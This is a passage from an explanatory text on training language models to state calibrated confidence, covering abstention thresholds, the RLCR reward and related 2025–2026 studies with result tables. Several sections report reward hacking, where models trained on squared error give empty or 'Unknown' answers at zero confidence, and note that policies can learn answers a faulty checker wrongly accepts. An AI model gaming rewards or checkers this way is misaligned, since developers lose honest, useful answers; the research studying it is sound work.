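which is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The penalty of 2 points used in earlier examples corresponds to t = 2/3.) With a 55% chance of being right about the Tay Bridge, a model gains 0.1 points on average by answering at t = 0.5 and loses 0.8 at t = 0.75. Giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives, because it only rescales the scores.

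Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know", and it gave very little. They argue that developers choose training methods by such scores, so the scores encourage guessing even when no one intends it. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so a model can adjust how often it answers.

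Their theory also gives a lower bound on the errors of a pretrained model. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound gets weaker as the model's distribution over texts moves away from that of its training data, which is a loss of calibration in a broad sense. They conclude that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such a model could still often say "I don't know" and state its confidence accurately when it does answer.

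Their experiments test how finished models respond to scoring rules, without training any model on the rule. They gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, then tried a simple way to reduce hallucination by having the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

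| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with consistency check | Wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Comparing models by accuracy alone also hides differences in how often they are wrong. On the same questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than 0.08 points.

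Explaining the scoring in the prompt helped a little. With a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered far too often.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved scores at every stated penalty, including zero. But at zero they used a different procedure, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the results don't show that a single method improves scores at every penalty.

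### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

A single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below t. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted models to state the chance itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

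$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

which is correctness minus the Brier score for that one answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by honestly stating confidence p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its most likely answer.

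The correctness term is essential because, without it, an honest model earns −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The table compares three answers to the Tay Bridge question, each with an honest confidence.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Reward from squared error alone | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 55% | −0.248 | 0.303 |
| 1878 | 30% | −0.210 | 0.090 |
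| 1066 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Squared error alone ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order. A model can minimize it by giving an absurd date and stating zero confidence.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared error in RLCR. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty. If the reward is correctness plus this score, an honest model's average reward is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 65%, so the model would get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

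Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that rewards like RLCR's are averages of the threshold rule over many values of t. Let the threshold be random, and count the model as answering whenever its stated confidence c is above the threshold. If thresholds have density 2(1 − t), the average scores for right and wrong answers are

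$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2,\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2,$$

which are exactly the RLCR rewards. Three quarters of these thresholds are below 50%, so RLCR amounts to a mixture of mostly lenient exams. A developer who cares more about confident mistakes can put more weight on high thresholds. When Tan and colleagues trained models with a range of such weightings, those with heavier penalties for overconfidence generally produced less overconfident models.

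### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question normally requires facts from two paragraphs, which appear among irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed. A program marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

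The comparison model was rewarded only for correctness. The table also shows two other ways to estimate confidence in that model's answers: a separate classifier trained to predict its mistakes, and the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The last two columns show average results across six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
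|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With a correctness reward, the model's Brier score equalled its error rate, as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower confidence overall, since a model that always stated 62.1% would have scored 0.235, close to RLCR's 0.21. But AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the stated confidence became useful for finding mistakes. This is a much clearer gain than PPO-M and PPO-C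 achieved by correcting preference-based rewards.

The row for token probability helps show whether training destroys information about mistakes or only distorts its scale. These probabilities were badly overconfident, but on HotpotQA they separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. The model trained for correctness still had useful information about its mistakes that its stated confidence didn't reflect. RLCR did better on the other question sets, where token probability reached an AUROC of only 0.60.

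An ablation showed that RLCR's better calibration came mostly from the reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when it skipped its uncertainty analysis, while the model trained for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 after it was instructed to write such an analysis, only a small reduction.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a version of the threshold rule that gave half credit for abstaining. They then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. It matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC 0.61. This would be expected if the reward taught the model to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%, but not to estimate that chance. Since the test forbade abstention, the result isn't evidence that the rule fails to teach a model when to abstain.

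RLCR worked less well in some other settings. In a model trained on mathematics problems, it cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but the separate classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78. A short round of SFT before RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. This model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because answers in its training had always been numbers. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

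Even the best results leave a large calibration error on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's ECE was still 0.21. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

### Deliberately wrong answers

Models do learn to stop attempting questions when the reward favours it. Damani and colleagues took a model trained for correctness and trained it further on the squared error alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE was perfect. Applying the reward only to the analysis and confidence prevented this, but AUROC reached only 0.53.

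Tan and colleagues tested a wider range of rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy on parts of two mathematics datasets and on their modified version of HotpotQA, in which some paragraphs are missing and questions are harder if those paragraphs were relevant.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
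| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |

With RLCR's weighting, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of that achieved with the correctness reward. Doubling the weight of the squared error cut accuracy on modified HotpotQA by 16% for easy questions and 54% for hard ones, so the model was mostly giving up on questions it would probably have got wrong. By the end of training, it might reply "Unknown" with zero confidence.

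This pattern follows from the reward. If k is the weight of the squared error, an honest model earns

$$p-kp(1-p),$$

which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, an answer pays only if it has a better than even chance of being right. That is the same threshold as in Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5, so what Tan and colleagues call reward hacking can also be useful abstention. A person who wants to know when a bridge fell may well prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 30% chance of being right. RLCR never gives an honest model a reason to abstain, since p² is above zero for any guess that might be right. It leaves the user to read the stated confidence and ignore weak guesses. The trouble with using k = 2 for abstention is that the reward treats "Unknown" and "1066" as the same zero-confidence answer.

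The theory also doesn't predict how training will turn out. On DeepMath, the doubled weight drove accuracy to zero even on easy questions, although the model had a better than even chance of answering many of them correctly. Early overconfidence might explain this. If a model states 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, the doubled squared error gives it an average reward of −0.13, so it gets a higher reward by giving up until it learns to state its confidence honestly. On hard BigMath questions, however, the same reward barely reduced accuracy, even though the model got only about a third of them right. Another reward that in theory encourages both accuracy and honesty lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53.1% to 33.1%. Developers therefore have to monitor accuracy on easy and hard questions separately, even when a reward has theoretical guarantees.

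### A few favourite numbers

RLCR can reward only the confidences that a model states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B and two other recent models almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems had a stated confidence below 50%, and the confidences stated for wrong answers clustered in the same way.

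The clustering persisted when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few frequently used confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Rare values improve slowly because the training signal depends on how often they occur. If the model states confidence value i with probability π_i and that value earns u_i on average, the gradient for its log-probability score before normalisation is

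$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u),$$

where ū is the average reward over all the values the model states. Suppose an answer is right 40% of the time and the model states either 95% or 40%. The honest value earns 0.30 more. If the model states it once in a thousand answers, the gradient is 0.0003, and if it states it half the time, the gradient is 0.076, about 250 times as large.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of SFT, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 40% of the answers are right, the targets are 70% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which average 40% over all the answers. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the training data covers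 the whole range evenly. They train the model on the confidence in every example, but on the reasoning only in correct ones. They report better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers with five reinforcement learning methods, at similar accuracy.

These results partly conflict with those of Damani and colleagues, who found that replacing the correctness reward with RLCR on Qwen3-8B raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA and from 0.62 to 0.71 on other questions. The training questions may explain the difference, because a missing paragraph is a more obvious reason for doubt than a flawed step in a mathematical argument. Developers should check the spread of stated confidence values as well as ECE and AUROC.

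### The need for a checker

All these rewards depend on something that can judge the facts, whether a reference answer, a search through Wikipedia or another language model. If the checker makes mistakes, calibrated confidence will match its verdicts and not the truth. Let the checker reject a share r of right answers and accept a share a of wrong ones. The confidence that earns most is then

$$q=p(1-r)+(1-p)a.$$

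With r = 10% and a = 20%, a model that is right 30% of the time gets the most reward by stating 41% confidence. Exact matching, as in the HotpotQA training, tends to reject right answers in unexpected wording, while a language model used as a judge may accept plausible mistakes. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers because unreliable checking can make training unstable. The policy can also learn to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts, just as it learns to exploit a reward model.

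Many requests, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence or explaining something to a ten-year-old, have no reference answer, so human comparisons remain useful for judging the responses. Comparisons can also help to judge whether a factual answer is relevant and clear, and whether it leaves out something that changes its meaning, such as the risk of an investment. Rewards for facts work best for the parts of an answer that someone can check, such as the year the Tay Bridge fell.

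People also have to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, because a fact-checker can't determine this. A confidence threshold of 50% may suit a pub quiz, while a question about a drug dose may call for 99%. Before training begins, labellers with time and sources can judge a sample of the checker's verdicts to give the developer an estimate of r and a. Repeating this during training shows whether r and a change as the policy learns.
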